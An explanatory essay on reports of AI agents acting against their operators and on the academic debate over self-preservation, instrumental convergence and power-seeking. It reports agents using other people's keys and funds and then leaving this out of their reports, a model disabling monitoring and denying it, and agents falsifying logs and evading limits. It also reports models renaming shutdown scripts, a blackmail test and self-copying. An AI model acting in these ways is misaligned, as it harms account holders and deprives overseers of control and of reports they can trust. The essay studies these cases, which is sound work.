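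The damage was small, but someone else may have been billed for the agents' requests. One of the keys the agents used belonged to another company, and the researchers couldn't tell whose account paid, according to TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'*.

In a third case, an agent spent currency from an account that wasn't its own. *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*, a Tom's Guide article, describes the incident based on a report by OpenAI. The agent ran on an internal research model and had to deploy software on Sepolia, a network where developers test programs using currency with no monetary value. When it couldn't get any of this currency in the usual way, it searched for accounts with publicly known recovery phrases and found one with enough funds. In its notes, the agent questioned whether using the funds was ethical, then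 decided that they were effectively abandoned and had no value anyway. It completed the task and left the source of the funds out of its final report. This happened on 26 June, but OpenAI didn't discover it until 25 September.

OpenAI concluded that the agent had relied on its own view of whether anyone would be harmed, when it needed the account holder's consent. The agent needed the money to finish a deployment. There is no evidence that it was trying to survive, as Tom's Guide suggests by comparing it to a thief who says he needs to steal to survive. It is less clear why the agent did not say where the money came from. It might have been hiding the truth, or it might have written an incomplete summary.

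In these incidents, agents pursued outcomes that people didn't want and broke limits to reach them, with no clear sign of a survival drive. None of the incidents caused harm on the scale that thesis A describes.

### How common such incidents are

The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the British Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has counted more than 1,600 reported real-world incidents so far in 2026, according to a column in Mint. These include cases of AI systems ignoring instructions, bypassing safeguards, inventing consent or acting against their users' intentions.

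The column doesn't explain how the observatory finds or verifies these reports, or whether two reports of the same event count twice. The number could also rise because more people use agents or report what agents do. It therefore roughly indicates how often people report this behaviour, but not what share of agents behave this way. It is even less useful for judging motive, because the total could include both agents that misunderstand an instruction and agents that deliberately ignore it.

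The same column in Mint gives an example that looks much more like the film robot. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was instructed not to disable monitoring while it modified some software. It removed the monitoring and then denied doing so, although it acknowledged in its recorded reasoning that the monitoring was gone. The column suggests that an agent might treat a restriction as one more obstacle to its task, or might handle conflicting instructions badly. Neither explanation requires a desire for freedom, though the example alone can't show which is right.

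### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the common headline claim that agents like these have "gone rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good clickbait but obscures important issues. Thorbecke similarly worries that attributing human motives to machines shifts responsibility away from the people who build and deploy them.

In *The 'War Games' problem*, Deven Desai of the Georgia Institute of Technology argues that computer scientists have long understood the danger of giving an agent a goal without controlling what it can and can't do. His example is the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a military computer tries to launch real missiles to win a game. On this view, the agents are software pursuing a fixed objective, and their makers are responsible for the agents' actions.

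The Hugging Face incident strongly supports this view. OpenAI set tasks that were partly impossible, turned off the hacking filters and let some agents run for days. It also had a warning on 4 July, when heavy activity by its agents caused an outage and led to a security investigation. OpenAI restarted the experiments three days later, after taking steps to fix the problem.

Wijk and colleagues emphasise different facts: hundreds of agents coordinated, many worked on falsifying their records, and many knew that they were exceeding their limits. None of this implies that the agents were conscious or malicious. Rowan Howard-Jones, one of the Swarmchasers researchers, uses "rogue" in a similarly modest sense, for an agent that acts outside the bounds of its task. Thorbecke reports her example: an agent asked to check a bank balance without being given the login details shouldn't hack the bank.

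The two sides can both hold an AI agent's operator responsible for what the agent does, however clever it is, just as a dog's owner is responsible when the dog digs under a fence.

They differ over whether "a fixed objective" describes what happened. OpenAI's instructions allowed the agents to exploit only the specified flaw, but the agents tried to pass by any route that might work, so their objective wasn't the one in their instructions. Some also worked on other agents' tasks at the expense of their own, which a fixed objective of passing their own tests doesn't explain. Training might explain it without anything like loyalty, since one researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases.

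These agents had limits, often recognised them, and shared ways to get around them, so developers need to do more than set limits. A barrier that stops one agent may not stop several hundred that pool what they learn, and developers can't rely on activity records that the agents can alter.

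## Self-preservation as a drive and as a means

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019, Zador and LeCun argued that intelligence does not require a survival instinct. They wrote that natural selection gave animals both because both helped them survive and reproduce. People have therefore mostly seen the two together, and many expect an intelligent machine to try to stay alive as animals do. AI systems never went through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set, without a survival instinct.

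Zador and LeCun made the same argument about the urge to dominate. Male elephants often fight for dominance, while female Asian elephants cooperate in close groups without a clear hierarchy. They took this and similar cases as a sign that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

Their argument is good support for the first premise of thesis A, that a system can have a goal without valuing its own existence, but it doesn't show that such a system would let people switch it off. The AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, found a gap in the essay's subheading, which says that AI never needed to evolve and so didn't develop a survival instinct. Even if evolution always produces such an instinct, something else might produce one too, just as birds got their wings from evolution and aeroplanes got theirs from engineers.

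### The coffee robot

LeCun shared the essay on Facebook, where Russell and several other researchers replied. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan for fetching the coffee then includes pressing the button. The robot needs no hatred or survival instinct to do this. Russell had already made the point in a *Vanity Fair* interview, saying that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

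Some numbers help to show what the argument depends on. Suppose the coffee is worth 10 to the robot, and there is a 0.2 chance that someone will switch it off before it delivers. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8. If it disables the switch at a cost of c, it gets 10 − c. It therefore disables the switch whenever c is below 2. More generally, it does so when

c < p × V

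where p is the chance of a shutdown and V is the value the robot would lose.

Zador objected that attacking people would be a terrible plan for most robots, because people might retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. He compared Russell's solution to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but not a natural answer. Russell replied that his conclusion held for the case as he had defined it. Both could be right, since Zador was saying that c in the formula is usually large, while Russell had described a case in which c is zero.

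Zador's objection is much weaker against quiet forms of resistance. Zador himself suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone, and Russell answered that this was among the things he wanted to avoid. A software agent's off switch may be a file that it can rename with one command, so c could be close to zero.

### When the motive ends

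LeCun first replied to Russell that the robot's self-preservation instinct disappears once it has brought the coffee, and that people can then turn it off. The formula gives the same result, because V is zero after the delivery. The next table shows how the result changes with the robot's task and horizon. The chance of a shutdown is 0.2 in every case, and in the cases with 1,000 coffees, a shutdown would come before the first delivery and prevent all 1,000.

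| The robot's situation | Value at stake (V) | It disables the switch if the cost is below |
|---|---|---|
| One coffee still to deliver | 10 | 2 |
| One coffee, certainly delivered | 0 | 0 |
| One coffee, 99% likely to have arrived | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 coffees still to deliver | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 coffees, but the robot counts only the next one | 10 | 2 |
| 1,000 coffees, each counting 1% less than the one before | about 1,000 | about 200 |

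LeCun's answer works well for a robot with one small task, but many of the jobs people want to give AI never end. A system that runs a power grid or answers a company's email always has more to do, so it always has a motive to keep running. A shorter horizon helps, as the fifth row shows, but it also makes the robot worse at anything that requires planning ahead, such as ordering more beans before the jar is empty.

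The third row shows a smaller problem. A robot that can't be quite sure it has succeeded still has a weak reason to stay on, perhaps to check the cup, though even a tiny downside to staying on would outweigh it.

LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than hardwired ones. Otherwise, he argued, orangutans and other non-social animals would try to dominate. In the coffee robot example, the strength of the motive depends on how much the robot could lose. With 1,000 deliveries at stake, it would give up the value of almost 200 coffees to disable its off switch. An orangutan that tried to dominate its neighbours would probably gain little and risk injury, so the fact that orangutans don't try doesn't show that instrumental motives are always weak.

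### Adding safeguards to the objective

LeCun's main answer was that people would put safeguards in the objective. He agreed that cars without brakes would kill people and asked why anyone would be stupid enough to leave out the brakes.

The simplest safeguard is a penalty for disabling the switch. If the penalty is 100, the robot with one coffee to deliver will never disable it, because it has only 2 to gain. The robot with 1,000 coffees to deliver has 2,000 to gain, so it will disable the switch as long as its other losses from doing so are below 1,900. Designers who use a fixed penalty must therefore know roughly how much the robot could gain by disabling the switch.

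The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, proposes a stronger rule. In the full text, which the website Human Progress also published, he suggests telling an AI never to resist shutdown and setting its reward to zero if it does. This grows with the stakes, because the robot would lose all 1,000 coffees. But the rule works only if resistance triggers it. Suppose the chance of this is q. The robot then disables the switch when

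c < (p − q) × V

The robot has nothing to gain from resisting if q is at least 0.2, but if q is 0.1, its motive to resist is half as strong as it was originally. The rule also has to define resistance, because a robot could delay being switched off without touching its switch, by locking the kitchen door or persuading its owner to wait until tomorrow. Richard Mallah made a similar point in the 2019 exchange when he said that there are too many caveats to add each one to an objective. He also thought that companies would have strong incentives to sell AI before it was safe enough.

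LeCun expected people to miss some problems, so he wanted objectives that people can change. Societies do this with laws, and he thought machines would be easier to correct than people because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly. This is an advantage, but changing a machine's objective can stop it from completing its original task, just as a shutdown can. If there is a 0.2 chance that someone will reprogram the coffee robot to make tea, and the robot still values only coffee, it has the same reason to block the update as it had to disable the switch.

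LeCun's last two safeguards apply after a machine has gone wrong. He noted that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, much as a virus can kill a far more intelligent human. He also claimed that a second machine built only to neutralise the first would always win if it had similar computing power, and he compared such machines to a police force with authority only over AI. These safeguards might defeat a robot that resists, but they don't remove its reason for resisting. The second machine would also need a well-designed objective.

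Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, who moderated much of the debate, suggested that Zador and LeCun might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem of misaligned values, while Russell wasn't willing to take the remaining risk with humanity's survival. This describes part of the disagreement, but nobody in the exchange gave a reason to think the chance was as high as 99.9%.

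### A robot that is unsure what people want

Penalties are meant to outweigh the robot's motive for disabling its switch. That motive comes from assuming that the robot has a fixed objective and knows exactly what it is, and Russell preferred to change this assumption. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues studied a model called the off-switch game, in which the robot's objective is to do what the person wants, but it doesn't know what that is. The robot can go ahead with a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide.

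Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that coffee is worth 10 to its owner and a 20% chance that she has a heart condition that makes coffee worth −30 to her. She knows which is true, and she will switch the robot off if the coffee would harm her.

- If the robot disables the switch and delivers the coffee, it can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.
- If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

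The chance of a shutdown is still 0.2. The first robot stood to lose from a shutdown, but this one gains, because its owner will use the switch only when the robot is about to make a mistake. It therefore leaves the switch alone even if disabling it carries no penalty. With 1,000 identical deliveries at stake, both totals grow by the same factor and the robot makes the same choice, so uncertainty is more robust than a fixed penalty.

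The result depends on how much the robot thinks its owner knows. Suppose she is as likely to stop good coffee as to let harmful coffee through. The robot in this example should still leave the switch alone if she is wrong less than about 43% of the time. If it becomes 99% sure that she wants coffee, it should leave the switch alone only if she is wrong less than about 3% of the time. If it is completely sure, any chance that she will make a mistake is a reason to disable the switch. A robot that learns more about its owner could therefore become less willing to let her stop it.

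Russell suggested in the 2019 exchange that uncertain systems should also be "minimally invasive" and leave alone any part of the world whose value is unclear to them. Bengio liked this approach, but thought teaching machines moral objectives still needed much more research. The approach also requires a robot whose objective includes satisfying its owner's wishes. A robot whose only objective is to deliver coffee could be very unsure what its owner wants and still disable its off switch.

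### What the 2019 debate left out

Turner (TurnTrout), who was working on the mathematics of instrumental convergence at the time, describes the debate as "really, really confused". He thinks the participants should have been arguing about how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, given the environment and a range of objectives that an agent might have. Russell gave one case in which resistance was the best plan, and Zador replied that such cases were rare, but neither had a way to count them. Turner and others later proved theorems that address this question.

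Turner has since found a mistake in his post, in which he treated reward as specifying a system's goal. He now thinks of reward as a signal that changes the network during training, so a robot rewarded for fetching coffee doesn't necessarily end up with fetching coffee as its goal, just as the agents in the maze didn't learn to look for cheese.

LeCun had made a related point in the debate. He said that developers train AI systems in advance to optimise an objective, and that the systems then carry out the task without regard to it. He concluded that they could not spontaneously depart from their original behaviour. This is less reassuring now than it was in 2019, because developers run today's models as agents that can try new strategies for days. A system can also follow its training exactly and still do something its designers didn't expect.

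The coffee example therefore shows what a robot that calculates well would do with a given objective. Predicting what a trained model will do also requires knowing where its behaviour came from.

### Four possible sources of self-preserving behaviour

A system might protect itself because its designers gave it a drive to survive, because staying on helps it do its task, because selection favoured systems that lasted, or because it learned the behaviour from human text. These explanations lead to different predictions.

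| Source | When the system protects itself | What would make it stop |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in drive | Whenever something threatens it, even if it has no task | Removing the drive |
| Means to a task | When it has enough left to gain | Finishing the task, or a replacement that would do it as well |
| Selection among systems | When this kind of behaviour helped earlier systems to last or spread | Changing which systems last and spread |
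| Imitation of human text | When the situation resembles one in which people protect themselves | Describing the situation differently |

A **built-in drive** is the easiest to avoid, because designers can leave it out. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Third Law of Robotics says that a robot must protect its own existence. Boudry rejects this law in Human Progress because it would create such a drive. A coffee robot with this drive would resist shutdown even after its last delivery, or when a better robot was ready to take over.

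If self-protection is a means to a task, the robot would accept the better replacement, and its resistance should rise and fall with the value at stake. But one explanation in ScienceAlert is that reinforcement learning trains a system to get around obstacles, including a person who threatens to shut it down. A model with this habit might resist even when it had very little to gain, because it wouldn't weigh gains and losses each time.

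Selection can act on systems that don't want anything. If some systems last longer or produce more copies than others, whatever helped them do so becomes more common. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition between AI developers already exposes AI to natural selection. Boudry and Simon Friedrich reply that the process is more like breeding domestic animals. Boudry writes in Human Progress that people decide which systems to "reproduce" and choose friendly and obedient ones.

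The comparison with breeding seems closer to how companies develop models today, but it also shows that people might select for traits they didn't intend. A company might keep a model running because its users have become attached to it. The model would then survive because it is charming, without ever resisting shutdown. Boudry accepts that selection would be much more dangerous if AI systems could copy themselves and spread outside human control. He compares this to domestic animals going feral and thinks governments should probably ban self-replicating AI.

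**Imitation** is the newest of these explanations because it depends on how developers make language models. Russell's coffee robot has no human instincts, but he now treats imitation as central. In a talk covered by Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he said that researchers tried until about 2020 to build machines that choose actions likely to succeed. Since then, he said, they have trained machines on what people write and say, producing "imitation humans". Russell expects these models to acquire the objectives of the people who wrote the text, including staying alive and gaining power.

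Imitation could also explain behaviour that doesn't help a model with its own task. Researchers at the University of California found that models sometimes acted to protect other models from shutdown. Fortune (2026) reports that the models might have learned this from how people protect those they care about.

Boudry also thinks that models take such behaviour from human text. Both he and Russell discuss a test in which a model blackmailed a person who planned to shut it down. Russell says that such tests show a "very strong self-preservation instinct", but Boudry thinks the model was continuing a story full of heavy hints, including colleagues who mourned its coming shutdown as if a friend were about to die. In a reply to a reader at Human Progress, he adds that the same models can resist shutdown or comply perfectly, depending on how the setup is worded.

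This is good evidence against a fixed survival drive, but it doesn't rule out self-protection as a means, since the coffee robot also resists in some situations and complies in others. To distinguish self-protection as a means from imitation, researchers could vary the number of coffees and the story separately. If only changes to the story affect whether the AI resists, imitation is the better explanation.

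The agents that attacked Hugging Face gave up their runs when they thought they had little left to gain, which fits self-protection as a means to other goals. It also fits imitation of people, since human stories often feature characters who sacrifice themselves for a group. Both explanations could apply to the same model, which might learn from human text how people avoid being stopped, then find during reinforcement learning that doing so helps it finish tasks.

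Role-play can still cause harm. Boudry himself says that a model's ability to slip into something like deception is reason enough not to give it free access to email and bank accounts.

### Harari and Marshall on learning to survive

Harari and the psychologist Peter Marshall disagreed in 2026 about whether survival comes before every other goal, according to an account of Marshall's article in The Conversation by Digi24, a Romanian news outlet. Harari had told The Economist that almost any entity first learns to survive as it develops, and that evolution pushes organisms towards survival. Elsewhere he called survival the most fundamental goal of any agent.

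Marshall answers that natural selection is a historical process that makes some traits more common over many generations, not an instruction to an individual rabbit to stay alive. If AI systems went through a similar process, we couldn't infer from that alone what it means for any one of them to continue.

He also thinks that continuing to exist means something different for a rabbit and for an AI. For a rabbit, staying alive consists of constantly rebuilding its body. The lining of its gut absorbs food, for example, and its body uses that food to replace the lining every few days. Death ends this process for good. An AI system depends on infrastructure that people maintain, and they can usually restart the system after switching it off. Harari acknowledged in the interview that it isn't clear what death means for an AI.

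In the shutdown tests that Marshall discusses, models moved or renamed the shutdown script, changed its permissions or replaced it with something harmless. They then went back to the maths problems they had been solving and did nothing else to keep themselves running. Marshall concludes that an unfinished task may be enough to produce resistance, and that this resistance can be dangerous without showing a desire to survive.

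Harari's claim is hard to reconcile with how developers train models. Unlike a young rabbit, a language model doesn't have to avoid death to keep learning, because its training continues after every mistake. A chess program can likewise become very good without learning to protect its power supply.

Marshall shows why self-preserving behaviour wouldn't prove a survival drive, but his argument also has a limit, because it doesn't rule out selection producing that behaviour. Selection produced rabbits that run from foxes without giving them any instruction. If selection among AI systems favoured those that were hard to switch off, people would have trouble switching them off, even if none of the systems valued its own existence.

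### The charge of anthropomorphism

More broadly, Boudry complains that people who fear AI takeover see their own evolved instincts in machines. He thinks the word "goal" encourages this mistake. He writes in Human Progress that a chess program has the goal of winning in a loose sense, but that goal applies only to the game, and no chess program resists being unplugged just before checkmate. He also quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's joke that women are an advanced form of intelligence that evolved without turning into ruthless conquerors.

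Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, which protects its plug, the chess program considers only moves on the board. It cannot represent someone unplugging it and has no move that would prevent this. The argument about self-protection as a means applies only to a system that can foresee its shutdown, can do something about it and has a goal that a shutdown would frustrate.

Boudry says that language models respond only when someone queries them and are completely indifferent to interruption. This description fits a chatbot between queries better than an agent carrying out a task. An agent can read an email about its own shutdown and use its tools to respond. Its task and training determine whether it also has a goal that the shutdown would frustrate.

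The charge of anthropomorphism is strongest against people who describe a machine's motives in human terms. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) discusses a test that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had publicly described. Researchers told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, then let it read that the company was abandoning this goal and shutting the chatbot down. They also explained how it could copy itself to another server. Hinton concluded, "They want to survive like we do." When Quanta Magazine questioned him, he replied that a sufficiently intelligent agent would see survival as a subgoal. But a subgoal is a means to something else, which is quite different from how people want to survive. The coffee robot would have copied itself too if it had as much at stake and as easy a way to escape.

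According to Futurism's *AI Godfather Warns That It's Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation*, Bengio fears that users who feel they are talking to a conscious being will want to give AI rights, and that people would then no longer be allowed to shut it down. A machine could therefore become hard to switch off because of what people believe about it, even if it did nothing to protect itself.

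## Whether most goals give a reason to survive and seek power

Russell's coffee robot has a reason to stay on because it has coffee to deliver. Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) claimed much more broadly that almost any goal gives a capable system such a reason. If they are right, people can predict part of what a very capable AI will do without knowing its goals.

Omohundro expected such systems to protect themselves, keep their goals from changing, improve their own abilities and acquire resources. Bostrom's list is almost the same but adds better technology. He called these aims convergent because they would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and he inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

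In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin quotes Bostrom's example of an agent that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. More computers would give it more digits, and people might switch it off, so it would often have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats. It might cooperate with people while that produced the most digits, then destroy humanity once doing so would produce more.

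Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people who worry about such agents need three separate claims:

- Usefulness: survival, power and resources would help with most goals.
- Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them.
- Catastrophe: these agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad compares power with money. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people want to be paid, few steal on a large scale, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Someone can therefore accept the usefulness claim and reject the other two.

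### From useful to worth pursuing

Something can be useful for an agent's goals and still not be worth pursuing, because of what the agent would have to give up to get it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him reach his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. He also describes an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would be irrational for this agent to hoard resources or invent new technology, because doing either would only delay the milk.

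Some people reply that power would cost a superintelligent agent much less than it costs us. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs are low is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This is true of some costs but not all. If an agent fetching milk spends one second renting another server, the milk arrives one second later. That delay is a cost whatever else the agent wants, and greater ability does reduce it.

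Sharadin finds another gap in Bostrom's argument. Agents have an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes their goals, so the argument needs an account of what promoting a goal means. Putting up an umbrella promotes the goal of staying dry, unless the umbrella is full of holes. Most cases are less clear. Buying a dairy farm makes an agent more likely to get milk than doing nothing would, but less likely to get it soon than walking to the shop would. Whether buying the farm promotes the goal of getting milk depends on which alternative it is compared with.

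Sharadin considers accounts based on probability and on how well an action fits a goal, and concludes that neither supports Bostrom's worrying conclusion. Even if another account did support it, that would show only that an agent has some reason to acquire extreme resources. The agent could have stronger reasons not to.

Gallow tests the pursuit claim more directly. He imagines an agent called Sia and gives her random desires by assigning a number to every way the world could turn out. He then asks whether she is more likely than chance to choose a given option. If she has five options, for example, an option counts as convergent in his weak sense when she is more than 20% likely to choose it.

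He finds that Sia is biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving her desires and choosing actions that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement, and concludes that the biases he did find at best weakly support the prediction of catastrophe.

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that Sia's desires are random, but he doubts it. A system trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary. This makes such systems' behaviour easier to predict, but it doesn't necessarily make them safer. A system that wants to do its task, like the coffee robot, has a reason to stay switched on that Sia may lack.

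### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues (2021) tried to prove a version of the claim. To illustrate their argument, suppose an agent can either press a button that shuts it down for good, or walk through a door, choose one of three rooms and stay there. It cares only about the reward of its final state, and it always picks the available state with the highest reward.

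Suppose the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four states is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best one time in four and one of the rooms is best three times in four. If there were 99 rooms, the agent would walk through the door 99 times in 100, without any fear of shutdown, because shutdown would be only one of 100 possible outcomes.

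Turner and colleagues counted rearrangements of rewards, so they didn't have to assume independent draws. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 4 in 6 of these, and a room gets it in the other 18.

The general theorem applies to two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. If the futures available after the first action include a relabelled copy of those available after the second, then the first action is optimal under at least as many rearrangements as the second. Shutdown leads to only one future, in which nothing changes, so it usually does badly in this comparison.

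The theorem makes strong assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and rewards depend only on which states the agent visits.
- The agent adds up its rewards over time, possibly counting later ones for less, and always finds the best plan.
- Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally.

The theorem doesn't address how training gives a system its goals, how well a real system plans or what happens to people. Turner and colleagues conjectured that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they didn't prove it. Thorstad points out that avoiding shutdown is different from seeking to disempower people. At most, the theorem explains why an agent that was already dangerous would be hard to stop. This limits its support for the catastrophe claim, but it bears directly on the dispute over the fourth premise of thesis A, which concerns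 whether people can stop a harmful system in time.

### Problems with counting outcomes

Thorstad also objects with a thought experiment he calls Dreamland. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large set of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave the set. In the small case, replacing the shutdown state with nine dreams would give twelve outcomes in total, and a dream would be the best outcome three times in four. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would now choose to enter Dreamland.

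If that is right, developers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If it's wrong, that is probably because a sensible agent would see nine ways of counting sheep as much the same. But then we can predict little about what the agent will do from the number of states on each side, and Turner and colleagues' argument depends on that number.

The figure of three in four depends on the rewards of the three rooms being independent. If the agent valued all three rooms for the same reason, their rewards would rise and fall together. In the extreme case they would always be equal, and the door would be best only half the time.

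Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on rearrangements of them. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If he could also blackmail or murder her, many more rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. The theorem matters for a real agent only if slightly different training could easily have given it one of the other arrangements. Thorstad doubts this for agents that can learn values from reasonably good examples.

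Krakovna and Kramár (2023) tried to account for training in the mathematics. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function consistent with good performance in the situations training covers. For a new situation, they took any reward function that favoured shutdown and swapped the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent could keep returning to. A sufficiently patient agent with the new rewards would avoid shutdown. If there are many states the agent could keep returning to, agents that accept shutdown become rare.

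In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely. If they were, an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would have learned nothing about whether to steal an albino snake. Today's models clearly generalise better than this, but not always correctly, as when the agents learned to go to a corner instead of looking for cheese. Real models fall somewhere between Thorstad's reliable learner and one that learns nothing beyond its examples, and neither side's argument establishes where.

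### A partial defence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original idea without relying on rewards that add up over time. He assumes that an agent maximises its expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. He assumes very little about the agent's goals, except that each outcome is equally likely to be the one it values.

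By Tarsney's definition, an agent gains power if it can still do everything it could before and can now do something more. Survival usually fits this definition. A destroyed agent can no longer affect the world, but a surviving agent can get the same result by doing nothing and can usually get other results too. An agent with random goals is therefore more likely to choose survival than destruction, and it may take some risk or give something up to survive.

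Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, so the two results seem to conflict. The difference may come from Tarsney's assumption that a surviving agent can get the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing, which he admits is an idealisation. Suppose the developers will install a better system only after the old one shuts down. The old system can't get this result by staying on and doing nothing. Staying on and shutting down then each make something possible that the other doesn't, and Tarsney's argument no longer shows which one the agent would prefer.

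Most real choices involve trade-offs like this. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what an agent with unknown goals will prefer. His proof compares two kinds of power, illustrated here with four possible outcomes. On one path, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. On the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a one in six chance. The table shows the agent's chance of getting an outcome it likes.

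| What the agent likes | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Any of three outcomes | 1 | 5/6 |
| Only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Which path gives an agent more useful power depends on its goals. An agent that is easily satisfied wants protection from the one bad result, while one that is hard to satisfy wants a better chance of the one good result.

Tarsney's results predict more when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete power, meaning it could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Almost any agent in his model would find this attractive unless it already expected a very good result or would have to sacrifice a lot in the attempt. The results predict much less if future AI systems have many rivals and none of them can get close to such power.

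An agent can sometimes gain power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without limiting the others' power. But when agents want different things and won't give way, one agent can gain power only by limiting what the others can do.

### When one useful means threatens another

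Bostrom's list includes keeping one's goals, but Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require this. Suppose the coffee robot lets someone turn it into a tea robot at noon. Before noon, it is still doing what it should to deliver coffee. After noon, delivering coffee is no longer its goal, so it isn't failing to pursue a goal it has.

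In a discussion of the paper, Southan said an agent might resist a new goal because it believed achieving that goal would be morally wrong. But the convergence thesis doesn't assume there are moral facts, so its defenders can't use such a belief to support it.

The obvious reply is that the robot decides before noon, when it still values coffee and so has a reason to refuse. Gallow's finding that Sia tends to preserve her desires fits this reply. The timing objection works better for an agent that aims only to serve whatever goal it has at the moment. Even then, the objection doesn't apply to survival, because a robot that is switched off at noon delivers neither coffee nor tea.

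Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, accepts the usual argument for convergence but uses it to argue against self-improvement, another item on the list. An AI that builds a more capable successor risks giving it different goals, the same problem people face when they build AI. Salib imagines an AI that people trained to make paper clips but that learned to value bending metal. It trains a better system on the same objective, and the new system discovers that casting paper clips is faster. The new system makes more paper clips, but the first AI would consider it a failure because it uses up metal on casting. Copying itself might not help either, because if the AI values only the metal that it bends itself, each copy would be a competitor.

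An AI would hold back from improving itself only if it could recognise this danger before it could improve itself safely. Salib expects that it would, because to see the risk, an AI needs to know only that it has goals and that a better system might have different ones. To improve itself safely, it must also be good at AI research and solve a problem that people haven't solved. He therefore predicts that progress would level off for a time once AI reached roughly human ability, at least if the AI had some influence over whether it was improved.

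Developers may not give the AI a say. Salib acknowledges that people could go on building better systems, and he suggests that existing systems might secretly sabotage the research to stop them. That would be a good reason to worry about AI that didn't want to improve itself. His argument also depends on the AI caring about its present goals in the future, which Southan, Ward and Semler say rationality doesn't require.

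### Whether agents would go far enough to cause a catastrophe

Many arguments for the catastrophe claim start from misalignment. Carlsmith argues that people will have strong incentives to build powerful agents, that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned agents that look attractive, and that some of the misaligned ones will seek power over people. He defends the last step by saying that power "is extremely useful to accomplishing objectives—indeed, it is so almost by definition" (quoted in Tarsney).

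Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. Carlsmith's argument for catastrophe requires agents that care far too little about disempowering people, or that value something else so much that it outweighs this harm.

Thorstad thinks the known failures fall well short of that. In one, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

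The tomato agent was a very simple system, and Thorstad is right that its mistake is weak evidence about a model trained on much of what people have written. But his test with GPT-4o is also weak evidence, because many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were exceeding their limits and carried on.

The catastrophe claim may also be stronger than Carlsmith needs. It concerns a wide range of intelligent agents, whereas he says only that some misaligned systems will seek power in harmful ways. If companies run millions of agents, a small share could be enough. Carlsmith's claim is therefore easier to defend, but he needs evidence about the agents companies are likely to build, rather than about what most possible agents would do.

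Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne concede more to the critics. In a reply to the philosopher Rory Svarc, they accept that it is still unsettled how strong the convergence argument is, and they agree with him that countries seek power without destroying all their rivals. But countries deter one another, and people might not be able to deter a much more powerful AI.

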